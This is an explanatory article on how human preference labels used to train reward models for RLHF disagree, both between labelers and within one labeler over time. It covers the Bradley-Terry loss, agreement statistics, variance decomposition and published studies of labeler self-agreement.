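# Disagreement in human preference labels: how labelers contradict themselves, change over time and differ from one another

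## How preference labels are collected and what reward models assume about them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgments of its responses. Developers pay or ask people, called labelers, to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use thousands of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They then train the language model further so that its responses get higher scores.

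Two labelers shown the same pair of responses often choose differently, and a labeler who sees the same pair again days later may reverse the earlier choice. Both kinds of conflict usually go into the same training set, where they look alike.

### From two responses to a trained model

Lambert gives a simple example of a preference label in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere and concludes that "it's basically just physics". A labeler picks the first response, and the developer stores the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. Lambert writes in the textbook that the chosen response only has to be better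 than the rejected one and need not be correct.

Many labeling interfaces ask how strongly a labeler prefers one response, for example on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used eight points and no tie, so a labeler who saw no difference still had to pick a side. Developers usually reduce these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference and a strong one become the same training example. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to preserve the strength of preference by requiring a larger score gap for strongly preferred responses, but it dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

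*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known published account of the whole process. It describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chose them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors first wrote example responses, on which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3. They then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt. Each ranking contains between 6 and 36 pairs, all from one person in one task, so the pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them into the training data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together in a batch.

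To build the reward model, developers take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. After this model has learned from the labels, it stands in for the labelers. The language model writes a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, write the quantity that the algorithm maximizes as

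R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the language model in training and π₀ the same model before this stage began. The subtracted term grows as the language model drifts away from its starting point, and β sets how heavily that counts. Part of its purpose is to keep the responses close to the kind that the reward model saw in training, since its scores have little support elsewhere.

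Labels for one reward model also arrive over time. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labeling company as six weeks of weekly batches. The buyer and vendor use the first weeks to calibrate, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of those early batches. Stiennon and colleagues changed their procedure while they were still collecting labels.

### Where developers still use human comparisons

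Human choices are now one source of feedback among several. Software can often check the answer to a mathematics problem or programming task, so developers can reward correct answers without asking people to judge them. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert places human preferences in questions where no such check exists, such as which of two poems is better, which explanation is clearer or which tone is kinder.

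Developers can also have a language model compare the responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, describes this as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with the probability that an AI system prefers it. AI labels appeal to developers in large part because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt and an AI preference less than one cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. "Noise" here includes differences between people that are not errors.

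Recent training reports describe combining these sources. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that fixed rules, AI feedback and a reward model trained on preference annotations were used together to train the Chinese model of that name. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a large open set of human comparisons that NVIDIA released and the reward models trained on it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in a passage reproduced on the website ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of workers the company engages through data platforms. For the latest models, the share of preference data that comes from people is not public. Lambert says that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, which fits with how little they publish about it.

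### The Bradley-Terry model

A preference label is a choice, and a reward model needs to output a score. Most developers connect the two with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each item has a positive "strength", and the chance that a judge picks item A over item B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to the power of a score r, the formula becomes

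P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 2, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeler prefers A. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. This is why Stiennon and colleagues could shift all scores after training so that their reference summaries averaged zero.

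Training consists of finding scores that make the recorded choices probable. For each label the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

With the gap of 1 from the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, for a label in favor of A and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, for a label in favor of B. The surprising label also changes the scores more, because each label moves the gap in proportion to the probability the model gave the opposite choice. A label in favor of A raises the gap in proportion to 0.27, while a label in favor of B lowers it in proportion to 0.73.

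If this pair has 100 labels, 73 for A and 27 for B, the pushes from the two sets of labels balance at a score gap of 1, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73. The model has then learned the split among the labels as a gap between two scores.

### One fixed preference, usually one label

The formula includes the prompt and the two responses, but has no term for who made the choice, when they made it, or how many comparisons they had already done. Developers who fit it to their data therefore treat every label as a noisy measurement of a single preference that all labelers share and that doesn't change over time.

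A single label from each person doesn't show whether that person would give the same answer again. Suppose a cook asks two regular customers which of two soups is better. Ana picks the lentil soup on Monday and the tomato soup on Thursday, although the recipes have not changed. Ben picks tomato every time because he dislikes lentils. Ana contradicts herself, whereas Ben has a stable preference that another customer may not share. If the cook asks each of them only once, on Monday, he gets one vote for each soup and cannot tell that Ana will change her answer by Thursday.

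The 73 labels for A and 27 for B could likewise come from 100 people who all lean mildly towards A but sometimes choose B, or from 73 people who would always choose A and 27 who would always choose B, and the fitted gap would be 1 in both cases.

Few researchers take the assumption literally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the Bradley-Terry model a local approximation to a complex feedback process and says it does not make human values "literally scalar or logistic". Researchers disagree about how often the approximation is good enough. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) break the assumption into three beliefs: that each person has a preference about the response, that the labeling task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal when people disagree. They consider this reasonable when labelers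 share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views across time and context, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons with a clear difference in quality plausibly meet these conditions. They have doubts about judgments of qualities such as harm, political neutrality and emotional support, where a labeler may have no settled view to report.

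Checking these conditions would take several labels per pair, and developers often buy just one. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the InstructGPT comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, to save money, and that repeated labels could have shown where contractors disagreed. Some tests of reward models also use single labels. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists "single human" as a label source for two of them, PPE and WQ-LMArena.

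Collecting only one label per pair also affects how the reward model is fitted. The loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores widens, so the label alone can't hold the prediction at 73%. The gap is limited because the same network must also score thousands of other pairs, where similar responses sometimes lose. Developers also typically make only one pass through the data, to limit overfitting. A prediction of 73% for a particular pair therefore depends largely on what labelers chose in other comparisons.

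### Measuring agreement

Where researchers do collect more than one label per pair, they have three common ways to express how well the labels match.

Percentage agreement is the share of pairs on which two labelers made the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the labelers who produced the InstructGPT training data, and 77.3% among a separate group hired without a screening test. In OpenAI's earlier project on summarizing Reddit posts, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and that the researchers, who had set the task, agreed with each other 73% of the time. Subtracting these figures from 100% does not give a labeler's error rate. If every labeler independently picked the more popular response 84% of the time on every pair, two of them would agree on only about 73% of pairs, counting both the times they both pick it and the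 times they both pick the other response.

Percentage agreement can mislead because two people who choose at random between two responses will still agree on about half of the pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The agreement expected by chance depends on the labelers' habits, such as how often each picks the response on the left of the screen. In the invented example below, two labelers agree on 74 of 100 pairs in every row, but how often they pick the left response varies from row to row.

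| Each labeler picks left | Both pick left | Both pick right | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 37 | 37 | 74% | 50% | 0.48 |
| 70 times | 57 | 17 | 74% | 58% | 0.38 |
| 80 times | 67 | 7 | 74% | 68% | 0.19 |

In the last row, two people who each favored the left side 80% of the time without reading anything would agree on 68 pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so the observed 74 is barely better than chance. If the order of the responses is random and labelers pay attention to the text, each side should win about half of the time, and kappa is then close to 2 × agreement − 1, with agreement written as a proportion. On that assumption, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45.

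Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the labels were assigned to the pairs at random. Basic kappa requires two labelers who judged the same items, but alpha works with any number of labelers and with missing labels, so it suits projects where each person sees a different portion of the pairs. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size. On a five-point scale, "A much better" against "A slightly better" can count as a smaller disagreement than "A much better" against "B much better".

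All three measures compare two or more sets of answers to the same items. They measure between-labeler agreement when the sets come from different people, and self-agreement, which the cook needed to know about Ana, when the sets come from one person on different occasions.

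## Separating the sources of disagreement

Of the cook's two regulars, Ana contradicted herself and Ben disliked lentils. If the cook asks his customers for marks out of ten instead of a choice, he will see two more kinds of difference. Suppose most people would give the tomato soup a 7. Clara gives it a 5 because she marks every soup two points lower than others do. Dora used to give it a 7, but she is slowly losing her liking for salt, so her marks for salty soups fall month by month. Ben still takes three points off anything with lentils, and Ana gives the same soup a 6 on Monday and an 8 on Thursday.

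### The parts of a judgment

These differences can all go into one sum. For labeler i and response j at time τ,

rating = m + q(j) + s(i) + t(i, j) + d(i, j, τ) + e

Here m is the average of all ratings and q(j) is the quality of the response, in the sense of how far labelers in general rate it above or below that average. Clara's severity is s(i), which is the same for every response. Ben's stable taste is t(i, j), which depends on both the person and the response. Dora's drift is d(i, j, τ), and Ana's random inconsistency is e. If the parts are unrelated to one another, their variances (average squared distances from the mean) add up:

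variance of ratings = σ²(quality) + σ²(severity) + σ²(taste) + σ²(drift) + σ²(inconsistency)

Only the first term tells a developer which responses are better. The other four all appear in the data as disagreement.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a closely related decomposition for labels of many kinds. It adds a term for items that confuse everybody and combines all variation within one person in a single term, so it doesn't separate drift from random inconsistency. When labels are categories rather than numbers, it treats the sum of the terms as a hidden quantity that a logistic or similar function turns into a probability. The same shift in the sum therefore changes the probability more when the choice is close. In the Bradley-Terry model, an extra point in A's favor raises the probability of choosing A from 50% to 73%, but only from 95%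 to 98%.

Chew and colleagues tried the method on 500 items on which four labelers had judged whether one sentence follows from another. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between labelers and 0.22 between rounds. When they counted only labels that the labeler later rejected, the standard deviation between items fell to 0.05 and the one between labelers rose to 1.19. The sizes of the components therefore depend heavily on whether an analyst compares labels with the consensus or with each labeler's own later judgment. However, four labelers are too few to estimate the variance between labelers precisely, and in the second round they judged earlier labels and explanations instead of labeling the items again.

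### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave these components other names in their book *Noise* (2021), which deals with professional judgments such as prison sentences and insurance premiums. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, summarize its two main equations:

mean squared error = bias² + system noise²

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

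Level noise corresponds to severity, as when one judge hands down longer sentences than another across all cases. Pattern noise covers judges' different reactions to particular cases. Occasion noise comes from passing influences such as fatigue or time pressure. Wahid and colleagues count it as a part of pattern noise, while Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, list it as a third kind of its own. The two usages agree once pattern noise is split into a stable part and an occasional part:

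system noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

The three terms on the right of the second equation are severity, taste and random inconsistency. Drift has no term of its own because it is neither stable nor confined to one occasion. Bias is also missing, because a bias that all labelers share produces no disagreement. If every labeler likes long responses more than the developer would want, the labels are wrong, but no analysis of disagreement can reveal the problem.

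Calling variation "noise" also implies that it is unwanted. Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that he and his coauthors define noise as "unwanted variability" and are thinking of organizations that want to speak with one voice, and that nobody would want all film reviewers to be identical. Ben's dislike of lentils is pattern noise if the cook wants one soup for everyone, but it is useful information if the cook can serve two.

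### Generalizability theory

In 1963, Lee Cronbach and his colleagues introduced generalizability theory, a general method for estimating such components. A researcher first lists the sources of variation in the measurement, such as raters, tasks and occasions, and has every rater judge every item on every occasion, or as near to that as the budget allows. The analysis, called a G study, estimates a variance for each source and each combination of sources. A second step, the D study, uses these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with more raters, tasks or occasions.

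Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, applied it to ratings of essays. Crossing students, tasks and raters gave them seven components: three for the single sources, three for the pairs of sources, and one for all three together, which also contains whatever is left over. A design that crosses responses, labelers and occasions yields seven as well:

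| Component | What it means for ratings of AI responses |
|---|---|
| Response | Quality |
| Labeler | Severity |
| Occasion | Everyone rates higher or lower on that day |
| Response × labeler | Stable taste |
| Labeler × occasion | One labeler becomes stricter or milder |
| Response × occasion | Everyone changes their view of certain responses |
| All three, plus remainder | Random inconsistency, and changes in one labeler's taste |

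*Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* reports an analysis of this form, with participants who rated artworks and faces in two sessions. With two sessions, a researcher can see that ratings changed but can't tell whether the change is part of a trend or day-to-day variation.

A hypothetical D study shows why it matters to separate taste from inconsistency. Suppose the variances are 4 for quality, 2 for taste and 4 for random inconsistency, and severity has no effect because the same labelers rate every response. One rating from one labeler has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 2 + 4) = 0.40, meaning that quality accounts for 40% of the variance. Averaging four ratings of each response from the same labeler divides only the inconsistency variance by four, which raises reliability to 4 / (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.57. Averaging one rating from each of four labelers also divides the taste variance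 by four, which raises reliability to 4 / (4 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.73. If labelers did not differ in taste, the two designs would be equally reliable.

Most published analyses lack the repeat ratings that this calculation needs. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* describes reviewers who read patients' case notes and rated how preventable each death was. For British ratings made on a scale of fixed categories, the case accounted for 27% of the variance, the reviewer for 14% and the residual for 58%. The residual combines how much a reviewer's ratings would vary on rereading the same notes with the stable differences between reviewers over particular cases, so it can't be attributed to carelessness alone or to difference of opinion alone.

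Percentages from such studies are also hard to compare, because researchers decompose different quantities. Hesselberg and colleagues attribute only 3.1% of the disagreement in grant reviews to stable reviewer tendencies, 24.1% to the application and 55.2% to the residual. They measured disagreement as the absolute distance between each score and the average for its application. If half of the reviewers were one point harsh and half one point lenient, their scores would typically be equally far from the average, so the analysis would show little difference between reviewers even though their severity differed considerably. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports both kinds of figure for doctors who judged whether AI answers to medical questions met set criteria. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in whether an answer passed, but only about 4% of the variance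 in whether the doctors disagreed.

### Constant severity cancels in a choice

Suppose response A deserves a 7 and response B a 6. Clara, who marks two points low, rates A, and a labeler of average severity rates B. The ratings are 5 and 6, and the worse response comes out ahead. If Clara instead compares the two responses herself, she sees a 5 against a 4 and picks A. In the notation above, leaving out drift, the difference between one labeler's views of the two responses is

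[m + q(A) + s + t(A) + e(A)] − [m + q(B) + s + t(B) + e(B)] = q(A) − q(B) + t(A) − t(B) + e(A) − e(B)

When a labeler compares two responses, her severity s affects both scores equally, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, whatever its size. If she grows stricter over the weeks, that cancels too, as long as she is equally strict with both responses when she compares them. Ratings still include severity, so a developer who averages ratings from different people has to estimate and subtract each person's severity.

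A constant offset in a rater's scores can greatly change the decisions made from them. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) had 880 configurations of language models rate the same 189 interviews. Two typical configurations were about equally good at ranking people who screened positive for depression above people who did not, but at the fixed cutoff for a positive screen, one would have flagged 24% of people and the other 80%. Lin found that a configuration's average overrating accounted for 91% of the variation in how many people it flagged, though the two quantities are partly linked because both come from the same scores.

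The cancellation fails when a labeler's severity does not shift A and B equally. This happens, for example, when a labeler is strict about factual errors but relaxed about style, and only A contains an error. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) presents a statistical model for ratings with one parameter for a rater's average severity and another for that rater's bias toward a particular subject. Average severity would cancel in a comparison, but the bias would not, because it is a form of taste.

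Labelers choosing between two responses can also habitually favor the one on the left, which can't happen when they rate single responses. Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, compute level noise as the spread of annotators' average labels. If preference labels were coded as left or right, the same calculation would measure differences in this habit and would miss differences in severity. When an interface asks how strong a preference is, a labeler can also habitually answer "much better" where others answer "slightly better".

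### What the gap between the two kinds of agreement measures

For preference labels there is a short route from agreement figures to the variance that taste produces (author's own arithmetic). Let p be the chance that a given labeler picks A from a given pair, and assume that separate answers are independent, like tosses of the same weighted coin. The labeler gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 1 − 2p + 2p². Averaged over labelers,

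self-agreement = 1 − 2 × mean(p) + 2 × mean(p²)

Two different labelers, drawn at random, both pick A with probability mean(p) × mean(p), so

between-labeler agreement = 1 − 2 × mean(p) + 2 × mean(p)²

The mean of the squares minus the square of the mean is the variance. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

self-agreement − between-labeler agreement = 2 × variance of p across labelers

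The same holds for a whole dataset if both agreement figures and the variance are averages over the same items and the same labelers.

If every labeler has a 0.8 chance of picking A, self-agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, and so is agreement between labelers. Two labelers then disagree on 32% of pairs even though they have the same chance of picking A. If self-agreement is instead 80% and between-labeler agreement is 70%, the variance across labelers of p, the chance of picking A, is half the gap, or 0.05. Labelers disagree with each other on 30% of pairs and with themselves on 20%, so random inconsistency accounts for two thirds of the disagreement between labelers and stable differences account for one third.

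The variance is an average, and different groups of labelers can produce the same one. In one group, about 91% of labelers pick A with probability 0.89 on every pair, and the other 9% pick B with the same probability. In another, everyone has the same leanings on four pairs out of five and repeats an answer 75% of the time, but on the fifth pair half of the labelers always pick A and half always pick B. In both groups, labelers agree with themselves about 80% of the time and with each other about 70% of the time. A developer would need agreement figures for individual labelers and individual pairs to tell which group it had hired.

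We can learn very little about differences in labelers' tastes from how often they agree with one another unless we also know how often they agree with themselves. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement between labelers for InstructGPT. If the contractors had also agreed with themselves 72.6% of the time, there would be no stable differences between them. If they had never contradicted themselves, the variance between labelers would be 0.137.

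A labeler's habit of favoring the response on one side can also distort the gap. The habit counts as taste if the repeat shows the two responses in the same positions, because the labeler looks consistent, and as inconsistency if the positions are swapped.

Researchers make a similar comparison for ratings of faces and voices using correlations, which are unaffected by a rater's constant severity. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, people's ratings of how dominant an unfamiliar face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings and at 0.37 with other people's. For how masculine or feminine a face looked, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79. If the ratings follow the sum given earlier, private taste makes up about 40% of the stable variation within a rater for dominance (0.25 / 0.62) and 9% for masculinity or femininity. *Appreciation of singing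 and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* estimates that private taste makes up 59% to 75% of the stable variance in ratings of how much people liked a voice, or 80% to 90% if severity counts as taste. The lower range is more relevant to choices between pairs, because severity cancels when a rater compares two items.

### Self-agreement plotted against elapsed time

When labelers answer the same question again after a single fixed delay, their self-agreement rate mixes random inconsistency with drift. Repeats after different delays can separate the two. Random inconsistency does not depend on the delay, so by itself it gives a flat line below 100% when self-agreement is plotted against the time between answers. Drift makes the line fall as the delay grows.

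If a labeler's chance of picking A changes from p₁ to p₂, self-agreement across the delay is lower than immediate self-agreement by the average of (p₂ − p₁)² (author's own arithmetic again). A fall from 80% to 76% therefore corresponds to a typical change of 0.2 in that chance. Because the change is squared, slow drift barely lowers self-agreement at first. The invented figures below assume immediate self-agreement of 80% and, where there is drift, a change of 0.1 per month.

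| What is present | Same day | 1 week | 1 month | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency only | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Inconsistency and drift | 80% | 80% | 79% | 71% |
| Inconsistency and memory | 92% | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| All three | 92% | 84% | 79% | 71% |

Memory inflates self-agreement when a pair is repeated soon after the first answer, because a labeler who recognizes the pair may repeat that answer without judging it again. Same-day self-agreement then comes out at 92%, and a researcher who trusts it will underestimate random inconsistency. When self-agreement falls as labelers forget their answers, the researcher will mistake the fall for drift. The researcher will also overestimate how much labelers differ. With between-labeler agreement at 70%, a self-agreement of 92% gives a between-labeler variance of 0.11, more than twice the true 0.05. A mood that lasts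 a whole session has much the same effect, because it affects both answers.

Researchers can put other items between the two showings to make remembering harder. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, examiners judged a median of 70 other sets of samples before a set came back. Longer delays weaken memory but give drift more time to build up, so no single delay eliminates the effects of both. In the table, one month comes close, but a researcher would know that only after seeing the other columns. A fall in agreement at long delays counts as drift only if the pair, the instructions and the interface have stayed the same. Measuring drift when the material keeps changing requires other methods.

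Repeats cost money and can introduce errors. Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, warns that the extra work makes carelessness and relaxed standards more likely. He proposes looking for circles within a single session, where a labeler prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who answers at random avoids any contradiction in 13 of 27 possible cases when ties are allowed, and in 6 of 8 when they are not. Amidei considers the measure unsuitable when ties are not allowed. He also thinks it less suitable for broad criteria such as overall quality, because a labeler may judge one pair on grammar and the next on style. These two restrictions rule out much preference data. The method also doesn't work on rankings like those for InstructGPT, because pairs taken from one ranking can never form a circle.

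### Which collection designs identify which component

The table below lists what a developer can learn about preference labels from common ways of collecting them, assuming the developer records who made each choice and randomizes the positions of the responses.

| Design | What it identifies | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | Side habits | Taste, drift and inconsistency |
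| Several labelers per pair, once each | Average preference on each pair, side habits | Taste, drift and inconsistency |
| One labeler repeats pairs after one delay | That labeler's self-agreement | Drift and inconsistency; nothing about other people |
| Several labelers repeat the same pairs after one delay | Taste that lasted over the delay | Drift and inconsistency |
| Several labelers repeat the same pairs after several delays | Taste, drift and inconsistency, if memory has faded | Drift and lasting moods at short delays |
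| Anchor items in many batches, with different labelers each time | Change in the pool's average preference | Drift in individuals and turnover in the pool |

Few studies ask labelers to judge the same item more than once. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviewed research on natural language processing and found that researchers rarely report self-agreement.

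With one label per pair, a developer cannot separate any of the components of a preference. The chance that the label is A equals the average of p, each labeler's probability of choosing A, across the labelers who might have received that pair. That average can be the same whether all labelers lean slightly toward A or some firmly prefer A and others firmly prefer B. Collecting more pairs does not help, because each new pair has its own unknown average and only one label.

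By assuming that pairs resemble one another, a developer can detect some stable preferences even when no labeler saw the same pair twice or shared one with a colleague. If one labeler picks the longer response in 90% of her pairs and her colleagues do so in 55% of theirs, she very probably has a stable preference for longer responses. This method works for features that the developer thought to measure, such as length, but it can't separate other preferences from random inconsistency.

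## How often labelers contradict themselves

Most published figures for self-agreement come from ratings and classification tasks, and they may not carry over to preference labels.

### Repeated choices between two AI responses

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains one of the few direct measurements of how often labelers contradict themselves. The study concerned chatbots that remember facts about their users. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed them pairs of responses to questions the participants had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one response used the participant's personal information and the other did not. Participants answered on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers.

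The labelers preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first answered "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 where they had first answered "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers decided that slight preferences were too unreliable and used only strong ones to test their reward model.

With only 75 answers, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 57% and 77% if the answers were independent. The range is wider in practice because the answers came from only ten people. The gap between strong and slight preferences is also uncertain. If both were equally stable, a gap this large would still appear by chance about one time in six.

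The other 32% of answers included ties as well as reversals. All 75 first answers favored a side, but participants could answer "about the same" the second time, and the researchers counted that as a failure to repeat the choice. Participants gave that answer 18% of the time in the main part of the study. Someone who answered at random with the same share of ties would repeat the original side about 41% of the time, so 68% is further above chance than a comparison with 50% would suggest.

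Other features of the study could have raised self-agreement. Participants may have remembered some pairs after three days. They were also judging answers to their own questions, so they probably had a clearer idea of what they wanted than a hired labeler has when judging answers to a stranger's prompt. And the researchers had picked, for each person, the 15 pairs out of 100 candidates in which personal information made the most difference, whereas many preference datasets contain pairs of responses that hardly differ.

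This 68% is not comparable to the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's labelers, because the two figures come from different people who judged different responses.

### Repeats in other labeling tasks

Abercrombie and colleagues searched the main archive of research on language processing, which lists more than 80,000 papers, and found 56 that reported self-agreement. They acknowledge that many of the other papers involve no labeling, but the number is still very low. More than half of the 56 concern machine translation. In 15 of them, the wait before repeating an item is unclear. In most of the rest, labelers saw the repeated items within the same session and may still have remembered their answers.

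Two of the 56 papers compared different delays between first and repeat labels. In one, people matched words in a sentence to words in its translation, and their self-agreement fell steadily as the delay grew from one week to two weeks and then a month. In the other, people rated items on a scale and contradicted themselves more often after a few days than after a few minutes. Either drift or fading memory would produce this pattern.

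Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items from each of four tasks and labeled them again two weeks later. The workers judged whether a message was offensive, whether a text was positive or negative, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether an expression referred to something. They agreed with themselves 74.2% of the time and with each other 66.7% of the time.

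The crowdworkers disagreed with themselves on 25.8% of items and with each other on 33.3%. Both figures come from the same people and items, so comparing them is legitimate here, and the arithmetic from the previous section also works with three possible labels. Inconsistency over two weeks therefore accounts for about 77% of the disagreement between crowdworkers, and stable differences account for the remaining 23%. The share due to inconsistency, which includes any drift over the two weeks, ranges from 66% for judging whether one sentence follows from another to 85% for judging whether a text is positive or negative. The researchers deliberately picked items on which earlier labelers had disagreed, so self-agreement on ordinary items is probably higher.

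The crowdworkers were all about equally consistent, so removing a few careless people would not have solved the problem. Experts also could not tell from reading an item why people disagreed about it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, but they often disagreed with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), and their final categories did not predict either kind of agreement.

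*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a task that looks more like preference labeling. Eight people read pairs of AI responses and rated how similar they were on a five-point scale. Each person saw three pairs again, in reversed order, after at least 12 other items. Out of 24 repeats, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 times for form and 19 times for meaning. No repeated rating moved by more than one point, whereas two different people's ratings were more than one point apart in 16% to 22% of comparisons. People differed from one another more than from themselves, at least within one session.

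*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) covers much longer delays, but for only one person. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into passages and gave each passage one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries between passages were fairly stable, with a kappa of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels were not, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had devised the labels and knew them well.

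| Source | What people judged | Delay | Repeats | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which of two AI responses is better | 3 days | 10 people, 75 comparisons | 68% |
| Qiu and colleagues | How similar two AI responses are | Same session | 8 people, 24 repeats per question | 67% to 79% |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Which of two or three labels fits a text | 2 weeks | 16 people, 200 items | 74% |
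| Shvets | Which of seven labels fits a passage | 5 weeks to 10 months | 1 person, 3 texts | Kappa 0.17 to 0.29 |

People may repeat a choice between two responses more consistently than a rating. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the contributions of 50 research papers twice and reproduced the relative order better than the exact scores. A labeler who is stricter one day would rate both responses lower, but the strictness wouldn't change which one they choose. Confirming this for AI responses would require the same people to rate and compare the same responses on two occasions.

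### Absent opinions and constructed preferences

Labelers sometimes contradict themselves because they are tired or misread a response. Ghafouri and colleagues emphasize two other explanations, which social scientists developed long before reward models existed.

The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion on these issues but answered anyway. Later researchers suggested that people do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and found that offering "I don't know" as an option changes the distribution of answers considerably. Similarly, labelers with no preference between two responses have to pick one if the interface doesn't allow ties.

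The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often work out a preference only when someone asks for it, using whichever considerations come to mind. They may choose A over B but give B the higher score when they rate each separately. They also respond differently to a treatment with a "90% survival rate" than to one with a "10% mortality rate", though these mean the same thing. A labeler may care about both the user's feelings and the user's time without having settled how much each should count. She may then choose a tactful response over a blunt one on Monday because she is thinking of the user's feelings, and reverse her choice on Thursday because she is thinking of the user's time.

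Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such answers can be useful. They consider a labeler's picking A in 75% of contexts a weak preference that a reward model can defensibly learn. They object to treating it the same as having no preference, or as giving answers that depend on the wording of the prompt.

Self-agreement alone can't show whether labelers have a mild preference on every pair or firm opinions on some pairs and none on the rest. Suppose, leaving ties aside, that labelers repeat 68% of their choices. They might favor one response in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, or they might have firm opinions on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Asking a third time would not help, because all three answers would match on 52% of pairs in both cases. With four answers per pair, all would match on 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second, and a researcher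 would need thousands of pairs to detect the difference. It would be cheaper to offer a "no preference" option, or to change the wording and see whether the answers change.

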